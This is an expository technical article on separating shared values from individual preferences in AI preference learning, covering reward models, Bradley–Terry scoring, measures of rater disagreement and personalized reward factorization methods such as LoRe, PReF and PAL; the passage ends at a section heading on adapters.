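# Separating Shared Values from Individual Preferences in a Single Model

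## What counts as a shared value, and what is being split?

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they chose. Nearly all of these people may want correct answers, but some want them blunt and others want them gentle. Ordinary training blends these shared and individual preferences into one set of numbers. Several newer designs try to separate them inside a single model. These designs have a shared part, which consists of parameters or a component of the score that is the same for every user, and a personal part, which differs by user or group. The shared part is meant to capture what people have in common. Whether it does depends on what "in common" means. The phrase has at least three reasonable meanings, which can lead to three different rankings of the same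 answers.

### Learning from comparisons

The model that writes the answers is usually called the policy. The standard way to train it on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks this process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons from people and fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. Finally, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are only reliable for answers like those it learned from.

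Much of this is about manner, as one of Lambert's examples shows. Someone writes that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. A blunt reply tells them they will be fine and should stop overthinking it, while a warm one first acknowledges that the situation is stressful. Both replies give usable advice, and which one a rater picks depends a good deal on the rater.

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

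P(a rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the choices people made are as probable as possible under this formula.

A popular variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a policy trained by RLHF contains an implied score for each answer. This score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy. DPO puts the score into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Because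 the score is computed from the policy, splitting the policy also splits the scoring.

An adapter is a small set of weights added to a frozen model to change its behavior. LoRA, the usual kind, adds a low-rank matrix, the product of two thin ones, to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 addition takes about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the original, so storing one per user or group is practical. A mixture of experts is a model with several sub-models, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes to the output for a given input.

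### What one pooled score hides

Reward models usually learn from everyone's pooled comparisons, with no record of who made which. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a subjective question that has two answers, the first preferred by 51% of users and the second by 49%. A developer who cannot tell users apart can always give the first answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or give each answer in proportion to its popularity, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Knowing who is asking would let the developer give each user the answer they prefer.

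The pooled score does not show the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 51% share corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.51/0.49), about 0.04. The reward model would learn the same difference if every rater found the answers almost equal and was only slightly more likely to choose the first. More data of the same sort would not help, because *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices reveal only the aggregate preference. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice of pooling to an assumption that all users share one preference and that disagreement is noise around it.

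The harm can fall on a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college application assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most feedback favors other content over information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students lose advice they need to pay for college. The scenario is hypothetical, but the weakness is general, because a comparison records which answer a rater chose and not how much depended on the choice.

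Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue more broadly for systems that can represent diverse values. Their practical reasons are that users will customize their assistants within limits set by developers, so someone has to know which values vary, and that modeling the variation may make it clearer where a given decision came from. They also give a political reason. Many societies consider accepting competing values to be a value in itself, and a system fitted to the average preference discards the differences between those values.

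There are also good reasons to keep part of a model's behavior the same for everyone. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that personalization adds nothing where users are unanimous. A model with a shared part and a personal part seems to allow both common standards and personalization. But Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that predicting one user's preferences accurately does not show that a system represents disagreement across a population. The personal part can work well for its users even if the shared part does not reflect a consensus.

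### Three readings of consensus

Suppose a reward model rates answers on accuracy, bluntness and warmth. An answer's score for a user is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by the user's weight for that feature. In this example, 60% of users have weights of (2, 1, 1) and the other 40% have weights of (2, −1, 0). The second group cares just as much about accuracy, but dislikes bluntness as strongly as the first group likes it and is indifferent to warmth.

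The *population average* is the mean of people's preferences, weighted by the number of people or labels expressing each. Weighting by people gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 for bluntness and (2, 0.2, 0.6) for all three features. The choice between people and labels matters when some people submit more labels than others. If members of the smaller group each submit twice as many comparisons as members of the larger one, they supply four sevenths of the labels, and the label-weighted average becomes (2, −0.14, 0.43), with the sign on bluntness reversed even though no one's preferences have changed.

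*Common ground* includes only what every group supports, at the strength of the least supportive group. Here it is (2, 0, 0). Bluntness drops out because one group opposes it, and warmth drops out because one group does not care about it. Methods for finding statements that a divided public can accept use the same idea. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) ranks proposals by the lowest rate of agreement in any population group. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project that drew on public input to decide how a language model should behave, uses a softer version that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement together. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one endorse one statement, and 60% of each group endorses another, the first ranks higher by head count, 66% to 60%. The second ranks higher under both the lowest-rate rule (0.6 against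 0.3) and the product (0.36 against 0.27).

*Cross-group agreement* is the support that remains after subtracting each group's known leaning. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system on the social network X that attaches user-written context to posts. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes it, the system predicts each rating from some baselines plus a term for how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The note's own baseline measures how helpful raters find it regardless of viewpoint, and the system uses that number to decide whether to publish the note. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) presents this method and the lowest-rate rule as two ways to find statements that bridge a divide, but they can select different statements.

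If the two groups in the example are at equal distances on either side of a neutral viewpoint, subtracting their leanings leaves the midpoint (2, 0, 0.5), which is the average with both groups counted equally. The midpoint keeps warmth at half strength, while the common ground has none. The result depends on which viewpoint counts as neutral. If it is the average rater's, which is closer to the larger group's, the same subtraction leaves the population average.

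These differences are large enough to change which answer ranks first. For example, three replies to one question might have these scores for accuracy, bluntness and warmth: (1, 0, 0) for a plain, fully accurate reply, (0.95, 1, 0) for a blunt, slightly less accurate one, and (0.8, 0, 1) for a warm one that is less accurate still.

| Scored by | Plain | Blunt | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% group (2, 1, 1) | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
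| The 40% group (2, −1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Population average (2, 0.2, 0.6) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Common ground (2, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Groups counted equally (2, 0, 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The population average ranks the warm reply first, although it is neither group's favorite. Common ground ranks the plain reply first. It also ranks the blunt reply above the warm one, even though the smaller group likes the blunt reply least, because setting a weight to zero removes objections as well as enthusiasm. To protect that group from replies it dislikes, one would have to rank each reply by the lowest score any group gives it, which puts the blunt reply last.

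A serious argument for the average comes from Shirali and colleagues, who prove that when one policy must serve several types of user, only a weighted sum of their scores gives a ranking that comparison data can determine. Using the lowest score fails because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, adding 5 to every score in one group changes none of that group's predicted choices but might change which group is worst off.

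Taking the minimum weight by weight, as the common ground here does, avoids this problem because the added constant doesn't affect the weights. But the result depends on how the features are defined. If we replace "accuracy" with "accuracy minus bluntness" and adjust the weights so that every score stays the same, the groups' weights become (2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 0), and their common ground is (2, 1, 0). In the original features, that is (2, −1, 0), exactly the smaller group's weights. Neither average changes under this relabeling. Anyone who claims to have found common ground therefore has to justify the choice of features as well as the arithmetic.

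An accurate average can also conceal errors about everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani describe a model that matches an even overall split between two options but gets both groups backwards, predicting 20% support where there is 80% and 80% where there is 20%. Pooled training also does not in general recover the average. In the 60/40 example, if two replies differ only by one unit of bluntness, 73% of the larger group and 27% of the smaller one pick the blunter reply. That is 54.6% overall, from which a pooled reward model would learn a weight of 0.185, while the true average is 0.2. The gap is small here, but Shirali and colleagues give cases in which the pooled ranking of answers differs from the ranking by average.

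### Shared values and shared machinery

Both groups' scores in the example depend on bluntness, so a reward model without a bluntness feature would predict both worse. But one group rewards bluntness and the other penalizes it. Bluntness is therefore only a shared feature, one that affects everyone's judgments but not necessarily in the same direction, while accuracy is a shared value.

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, found both patterns in ordinary human judgment, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The paper compared progressively freer models of how people differ. In one, people could care more or less about each shared feature, but always in the same direction as everyone else. In a freer one, they could also reverse direction. The first model was enough for faces. In one set of attractiveness ratings, only 1.6% of 2,501 raters had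 weights pointing against the population's. Reversals were more common among 553 people who rated artworks, 28% of whom went against the population's preference between abstract and figurative art. These raters were the tail of a continuous spread, with no gap separating them from the rest.

Two further results make it harder to infer values from shared features. When a different sample of people rated the same artworks, the opposing tail was much smaller, so whether a feature counts as a shared value can depend on who is asked. For jokes, agreement was weaker than in any other dataset, but allowing reversals hardly improved the predictions, so weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean that people want opposite things.

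*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) models rewards with a reward basis, a small set of learned scoring functions that all users share and each user weights differently. It splits each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation. Weights can be negative, so one user can reward what another penalizes, which means users can share the basis without sharing values. The better candidate for shared values is the population direction, the single scoring direction left when every user's personal deviation is set to zero. The fit pools all comparisons and counts users in proportion to how much data they gave, so this direction is closest to a population average weighted by number of labels. The procedure does not filter out preferences that a minority opposes.

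### Where the split can be made

A split between shared and personal values is easiest to inspect in the reward model. If a user's score is the sum of a shared term and a personal term, an auditor can delete the personal term and study what remains. In a related method, Barreto and colleagues learn common features from many raters and then fit only the coefficients for a new user. But users see the policy's answers rather than the reward model's scores, and a clean separation in the reward model does not guarantee one in the policy trained on it.

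A developer can instead divide the policy's own weights, for example by keeping one base model for everyone and giving each user or group an adapter, or by using a gate to select among experts. The shared part is easy to locate because it is the weights that do not change between users, but its content is harder to state because those weights hold grammar and geography along with any values. An adapter trained for one user can also override the shared weights.

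The last option keeps the weights the same for everyone and puts the differences between users in the input. Dong and colleagues describe one reward model that receives a user's identifier before the prompt, and another that receives a learned numerical summary of the user. The second is trained on a blend of two objectives, predicting each choice given the user's identity and predicting the same choice for a generic user. Similarly, a policy can be given a description of the user before the question. Because all users share the same parameters, there is no personal component to remove. One can only leave out the description and see what the model does by default, which need not match any of the three readings of consensus.

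## What can preference data say about disagreement?

Every design that splits a model into shared and personal parts learns the split from comparisons, so it can only separate differences that show up in them. As the earlier 51/49 example showed, anonymous forced choices look the same whether raters hold firm opposing views or barely have a preference. A personal part can learn who wants which answer when views are firm, but has little to learn when preferences are weak.

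### Three quantities behind one percentage

Saravanan and colleagues analyze this problem with a simple model. Each rater has a stable type, which covers their values but also lasting habits, such as how they read the instructions. For a given pair, the rater prefers A (scored +1), prefers B (−1) or gives a non-binary response (0), such as a tie or a refusal. The same rater may respond differently on different days, so the model describes each rater by their mean response m, a number between −1 and 1. Three quantities then describe the pair:

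- *Aggregate preference* (μ) is the mean of m over all raters.
- *Persistent disagreement* (τ) is the variance of m between raters.
- *Non-binary share* (α) is the proportion of responses that are 0.

Labels can vary even when raters have no persistent disagreement. If every rater picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the labels vary a lot, but m is 0.4 for everyone and τ is zero.

A forced-choice interface hides the zeros. Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters without a preference toss a fair coin, which makes the share of votes for A equal to (1 + μ)/2. With enough votes, one can calculate μ. But α can be anything up to 1 − |μ|, and τ can be anything up to 1 − α − μ². The paper proves that every combination within these limits produces the same votes. At a 50/50 split, μ is 0 and three very different populations fit the data:

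| Population | τ | α | One rater asked twice gives different answers | Raters who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| No one has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

A developer should respond differently to each population. Wavering is noise, which training can average out. Two firm camps are a reason to personalize. If no one has a preference, the system might ask a clarifying question or leave the answers unranked. But any test that uses anonymous votes to tell two of these populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however many votes it uses. It is also optimistic to assume that raters without a preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. If they tend to click on the longer answer, for example, even the estimate of μ will be wrong.

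### Asking the same person twice

Repeat labels can reveal persistent disagreement. With choices coded as +1 and −1, the product of two labels is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the probability that they differ is (1 − the expected product)/2. Two different raters respond independently, which makes their expected product μ². For one rater asked twice, the expected product is that rater's m². Averaged over raters, this is μ² + τ, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Subtracting one disagreement rate from the other gives

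P(two people disagree) − P(one person disagrees with themselves) = (1 − μ²)/2 − (1 − μ² − τ)/2 = τ/2.

Suppose 70% of votes go to A. Two different people disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If one person asked twice gives different answers 12% of the time, persistent disagreement, τ, is 2 × (0.42 − 0.12) = 0.60. One population that fits these numbers has 73% of people choosing A about 94% of the time and 27% choosing it about 6% of the time. If one person asked twice also gave different answers 42% of the time, τ would be zero, and everyone would have the same 70% chance of choosing A.

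Repeats also put an upper bound on the non-binary share, which in this example is 1 − 0.16 − 0.60 = 0.24. Finding the actual share requires an interface that lets raters abstain. Abstention data without repeats is not enough either, because it cannot distinguish raters in firm camps from raters who waver. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and abstention together determine all three quantities.

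The identity assumes that a rater's two answers are independent once their type is fixed. Raters who remember their earlier choice and repeat it will seem more consistent than they are, which inflates τ. Waiting longer between the two answers reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds. A high τ also does not necessarily reflect a difference in values, since two raters who consistently interpret "helpful" differently will also disagree persistently.

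Few preference datasets contain the data needed for this calculation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses to their own past queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called a response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Ties made up 18% of the usable judgments in the main study. So a single label can be a fairly unreliable record of what someone wants, at least for this task. But the study can't be used to estimate τ, because each participant judged responses to their own queries and no two people compared the same responses.

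*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has the opposite gap, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs but no repeat judgments. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. The paper treats this figure as a practical ceiling on a model's accuracy and attributes most of its model's errors to ambiguous pairs. That conclusion doesn't follow without repeats, because a disagreement rate of 28.6% is compatible with an average τ anywhere from 0 to 0.57. At the top of that range, each expert would be perfectly consistent but the experts would apply different standards, and a model told which expert was judging could exceed the ceiling.

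Some evidence suggests that ambiguity is not always the main cause of disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the variation in human labels into parts due to the items, the annotators and the relationships between annotators. In its case study, much of the disagreement reflected annotators' stable individual tendencies and consistent patterns in who agreed or clashed with whom. The case study covers only one labeling task, but it shows why developers shouldn't assume that disagreement is noise.

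### What pooled training learns instead

Developers often pool anonymous comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the observed choice probabilities. When raters differ, there may be no single set of scores that matches those probabilities exactly, in which case the fitted scores only approximate them.

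Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the model's input, including who the rater is. They prove that the compromise pooled training reaches is a ranking by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly sampled pairs and a sufficiently flexible model.

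Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization (DPO) produces the same ranking. Their example has three equally common types of reader who want summaries of different lengths. The last row of the table assumes that everyone always picks the summary they value more and splits ties evenly.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
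| Value to type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value but win the most comparisons. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula instead, the margin shrinks to 50.3% against 49.8%, but medium still comes first. The Borda count reflects how many alternatives an answer beats for each person and mostly ignores by how much. A small group with extreme preferences therefore cannot dominate the result, but a shared part trained this way may favor answers that no one feels strongly about.

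Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the Borda count ranks answers in the same order as the average if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This guarantee does not apply when some answers divide people and others do not, which is the case that separating shared from personal values is meant to handle.

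The pooled ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Another example from Shirali and colleagues has three answers and two equally common user types. DPO reverses its ranking of two of the answers when the third's share of the sampled alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, even with unlimited data. They also estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. The content of a shared part may therefore depend partly on which answers were compared in the training set.

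### What information about raters adds

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to a broad class of choice models and ask how much information about raters would help. Knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough to estimate how much users' score differences vary. DPO can use that estimate to correct part of its error.

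If every user type labels every comparison, training can recover the average exactly, but only by using the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose one type scores A 3 points above B and another scores it 1 point below. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both choose A with probability 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256, and both choose B with probability 0.047 × 0.731 = 0.035. The ratio is about 7.4, or e², so the score differences add up to 2 and average 1. Training on unanimous votes therefore recovers the population average rather than common ground, and here it favors A even though one of the two types prefers B.

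Dropping the comparisons where the two types disagree also discards 71% of the data in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss function that trains the policy directly can reliably find the best policy for the average only if it ignores every comparison with disagreement. In a test with simulated users who preferred different lengths, training on unanimous labels raised the policy's agreement with the true average ranking from 67.4% to 71.7%. To avoid discarding data, they suggest fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and using the averages to relabel the comparisons.

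### Why a third answer helps

Another approach is to show each person three answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) covers the case where users weight known features of an answer differently and each user makes just one choice. Suppose the only feature is bluntness, and half the users give it a weight of 1 and half give it −1. The two halves cancel out, so the vote between any two answers is 50/50. It would also be 50/50 if the weights were 3 and −3, or if nobody cared about bluntness.

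Now suppose there are three answers with bluntness of 2, 0 and −2, and the probability of choosing each is proportional to e raised to its score. The half of users who like bluntness choose the answers about 87%, 12% and 2% of the time, and the other half show the reverse pattern. Overall, the answers get about 44%, 12% and 44% of the vote. If no users cared about bluntness, each answer would get a third. We can detect the split from the middle answer's low share, because few users in either half choose it.

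Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that if each user picks one of three answers, the choices of enough users determine the whole distribution of weights. The answers must vary enough in their features, the answers a user sees must not depend on that user's preferences, and extreme weights must be rare enough. The result also assumes a particular formula for the randomness in people's choices, which the repeat-label identity does not require. Adding a "no preference" button below two answers cannot replace the third answer, because the vote between two opposed camps would still be 50/50.

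Letting users choose among three options instead of two improved predictions modestly in tests by Chidambaram and colleagues. They simulated three types of user, two of them with exactly opposite preferences, choosing between phrases that describe personality. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each user's type and training a policy for each type. With one choice between two phrases per user, it predicted the opposed types' preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. With one choice among three, accuracy was 58.4% for both. When the users' types were known during training, the policies reached 76.0% and 77.3%. Some of the improvement from three-way choices may reflect extra information, because each one rejects two phrases.

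Developers can also ask each user for many ordinary comparisons. If these vary along every feature, they eventually determine the user's weights, but this takes at least as many comparisons as there are features. That is impractical for a reward model with thousands of features per user.

### More labels or more raters?

With a limited budget, a developer has to choose between recruiting more raters and collecting more labels from each. Barreto and colleagues study how far a model's loss on the training data can be from its loss across the whole population. The loss measures prediction error, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For a given model, m raters and n labels per rater, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

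(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

W is the average variance of the loss within one rater's labels, and B is the variance between raters' average losses. More labels per rater reduce W/n but leave B unchanged, so the bound approaches zero only as the number of raters grows.

Suppose W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With 100 raters giving 10 labels each, the bound is 0.047. Unlimited labels from the same 100 people would only reduce it to 0.042. If the 1,000 labels came one each from 1,000 people, the bound would be 0.020.

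For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each rater gives only one. But the bound concerns only how well the data represent the population. One label provides no evidence of a rater's consistency, and a single choice between two answers provides little evidence of their weights. A dataset meant to represent the population and also describe individuals needs many raters, with several labels from at least some of them.

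Extra raters also need sufficiently varied preferences. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies models that combine shared learned features with individual weights. In the earlier example, the two groups weighted accuracy, bluntness and warmth at (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 0). If a model overestimated an answer's accuracy by 1 and its bluntness by 2 but underestimated its warmth by 4, neither group's score would change. Comparisons from these groups could therefore never reveal the mistake, but a new user who cared only about warmth would get bad recommendations.

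Kang's condition requires users' weights to cover every direction in feature space that could change someone's best answer. Weights that span all directions are sufficient, but this takes at least as many users as features. Users do not have to disagree about a feature to meet this condition. If everyone values accuracy equally, their choices can still help a model learn which answers are accurate.

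The benefit is lower regret, which is the total value users lose when the model recommends something other than their best answer. If the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current estimates keeps its regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Kang proves that when the condition fails, regret for a broad class of learners grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

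It is less clear how much the diversity condition matters in practice. Kang also assumes that each user's best answer beats the next best by a fixed margin and that the set of possible models is well behaved. The paper's guarantee for learning from previously collected data relies on these two assumptions but not on the diversity condition, so they may already rule out many of the hard cases. In the main simulation, with 10 users and 10 features, regret leveled off as predicted, but the simulated users met the diversity condition, so the simulation did not test what happens when it fails.

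### What a dataset should record

At a minimum, the dataset should show which labels came from the same rater. An arbitrary ID number is enough, and Barreto and colleagues note that it need not reveal who the person is. Several people should judge the same pairs, and some of them should judge those pairs again after a delay, without seeing their previous choices. Persistent disagreement cannot be calculated from the repeat-label identity without both the shared pairs and the repeat judgments.

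The interface should let raters say either that they have no preference or that they can't judge, because α combines the two. Some questions could offer three answers. Developers should also record how they chose the competing answers, since this choice can change the pooled ranking.

Measuring disagreement about a single pair takes a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes sufficient to decide whether τ and α lie above or below chosen thresholds. If the true values are at least 0.1 from the thresholds, their formulas for 95% confidence give about 15,000 repeat pairs, 61,000 ordinary labels and 1,000 labels with an abstention option for each comparison. These guarantees are conservative, so fewer labels may be enough.

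Estimating the average for a whole topic takes far fewer labels per pair, because the repeat-label identity also holds for disagreement rates averaged over many pairs. If 2,000 different raters each repeated one comparison and 12% changed their answer, the standard error on that rate would be about 0.7 percentage points. A developer could collect a few labels from each member of a large and varied group and ask a smaller panel for repeats. This would show which topics have enough persistent disagreement to justify a personal part, but it would rarely show whether disagreement about an individual pair of answers is persistent.

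## How do reward models combine shared features with personal weights?

Even when a dataset records who made each comparison, it usually has too few comparisons from any one person to train a separate reward model for them. The common solution is to learn a few scoring functions from everyone's comparisons and then estimate how much weight each person gives each function. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict how someone will rate a film they haven't seen.

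### From a table of scores to a reward basis

Imagine a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, where every cell holds the score that user would give that item. The earlier table of plain, blunt and warm replies is a small example. Collaborative ranking tries to fill in a table like this from a few comparisons per user. This would be hopeless if the cells were unrelated, so the method assumes that the table P is the product of two much thinner tables:

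P = W × R.

Each row of R contains one basis function's scores for all the items, and each row of W contains one user's weights on those functions. With 1,000 users, 10,000 items and 5 basis functions, P has 10 million cells, but W and R together have only 55,000 numbers. Each user's comparisons help to estimate R, so they also help to predict the missing preferences of people with similar tastes.

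A language model can write a practically unlimited number of answers, so R cannot be a finite table. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the table with a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs B scores. The experiments build this network from an existing reward model, which turns each answer into 4,096 numbers just before computing its final score. LoRe keeps that model frozen and adds one layer that converts the 4,096 numbers into B scores. A developer with more data could replace the layer with a small network, or also fine-tune the existing model with LoRA.

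A user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of the B scores. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so each user's reward function is a weighted average of the basis functions. Training fits the basis functions and all the users' weights together, using the Bradley–Terry formula. It averages the error within each user before summing across users, so a person with 300 comparisons counts no more than a person with 30.

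For a new user, LoRe freezes the basis and fits only the B weights. Suppose training on the earlier 60/40 population produced two basis functions that match the two groups' weights for accuracy, bluntness and warmth, (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 0). LoRe then has to fit only one number for a new user, the share a of the first function. If two replies differ only by one unit of bluntness, the user's score difference is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. If the user picks the blunter reply in 6 out of 10 such pairs, the score difference is about 0.41, so a is about 0.70 and the user's weights are about (2, 0.41, 0.70).

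The user was never asked about warmth, but the model inferred a weight of 0.70 because earlier users who liked bluntness also liked warmth. Inferring weights this way lets the model learn from a few answers, but it will be wrong for someone who likes bluntness and dislikes warmth. The constraint on the weights also limits how strong a preference the model can represent. If the new user picked the blunter reply 9 times out of 10, the fit would stop at a = 1, where the predicted probability of that choice is only 73%.

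### Features people can like or dislike

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues has the same structure but allows negative weights, so a user can dislike a feature that others like. LoRe's experiments trained one layer on top of a frozen model, whereas Barreto and colleagues replaced the final layer of a small language model with several feature outputs and trained the whole network. For a new user, they freeze the network and fit that user's weights by logistic regression. This problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

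A reward model has to learn its shared features from data that links each choice to the user who made it. If users are evenly split over bluntness, for example, a reward model trained on their pooled choices gains nothing from representing it. Personal weights added later cannot restore the missing feature, and they brought no benefit in tests by Barreto and colleagues. With too many features, however, the model can behave like a collection of separate reward models with little in common.

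*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar method, PReF. Its weights, too, can be positive or negative, and it mainly adds ways to fit them. Learning the features and weights together is unstable because the model multiplies two sets of unknown numbers. PReF therefore arranges the observed choices in a table of users by answer pairs and finds a rough starting point with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization. It then refines the features and weights on the choices themselves, with a penalty on large user weights.

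PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. After each answer, it finds the combination of features for which that user's preferences are most uncertain, then generates two answers that differ as much as possible along that combination. If someone has judged several pairs that differed in bluntness but none that differed in warmth, the next pair will mostly differ in warmth. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough. Before the first question, the penalty on large weights sets all the user's weights to zero, so every answer gets the same score. A PReF model therefore has no built-in default for what people generally want.

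### Ideal points and prototypes

With a linear weight on bluntness, a user always wants more of it or always wants less. PAL, Chen and colleagues' method, can represent someone who wants a moderate amount. It places answers and users in the same space and assumes that people prefer answers close to their ideal point. Each ideal point is a blend of a few prototype points that all users share, with non-negative weights that add up to one.

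For example, suppose two prototypes are at 3 and 8 on a bluntness scale, and a user can choose among replies at 2, 6 and 9. The reply at 2 is closest to the prototype at 3, and the reply at 9 is closest to the prototype at 8. A user who is an equal blend of the two has an ideal point of 5.5 and prefers the reply at 6, which is not the closest reply to either prototype.

Chen and colleagues describe two versions of PAL. In the first, a user's ideal point is the same for every prompt, and a learned network transforms the space so that distances in it match people's judgments. In the second, each prototype is a function of the prompt, so the model can represent someone who wants bluntness in a code review and gentleness in a conversation about grief. The second version also replaces distance with a measure of alignment between the answer and the ideal point, and Bose and colleagues show that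 it is a special case of LoRe's weighted sum. For a new user, PAL learns only the blending weights and keeps everything else frozen. If the user hasn't provided any comparisons, Chen and colleagues suggest using the average of earlier users' weights.

PAL's distance version appears to contain a shared preference. In the transformed space, let f be the position of an answer and a the user's ideal point. The negative squared distance between them is

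−|f|² + 2a·f − |a|².

The last term is the same for every answer, so it drops out of comparisons. The middle term varies by user. The first term, −|f|², is the same for every user, but it reflects the choice of coordinates rather than agreement among users. Because |f| is the distance from the origin of the space, moving the origin changes this term without changing the distance between any user and answer, or any prediction.

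### Inferring the weights without fitting them

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires no fitting for new users. An encoder trained on earlier users turns each of a new user's comparisons into an estimate of the user's position in a preference space and its uncertainty. The method combines these estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. Each basis function also has a position and a spread in the same space, and the method gives the most weight to the functions closest to the user.

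The combined uncertainty depends on how certain the individual estimates are but not on whether they agree, so two contradictory comparisons can leave the uncertainty about a user's position as low as two consistent ones would. Contradiction affects the reward's uncertainty only indirectly. It can place the user between several basis functions, which spreads out the weights, and the training objective treats rewards from spread-out weights as less certain when the functions disagree about an answer.

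| Method | Same for all users and frozen for a new one | Found separately for a new user | Weights allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Basis functions | Blend of the functions | Non-negative, sum to one |
| Reward-feature model | Features | Weight on each feature | Any sign |
| PReF | Base functions | Weight on each function, from selected questions | Any sign |
| PAL | Prototypes and the map into the shared space | Blend of the prototypes | Non-negative, sum to one |
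| Lee and colleagues | Basis functions, their positions and the encoder | Nothing fitted; the encoder infers the blend | Non-negative, sum to one |

### Sharing part of an adapter

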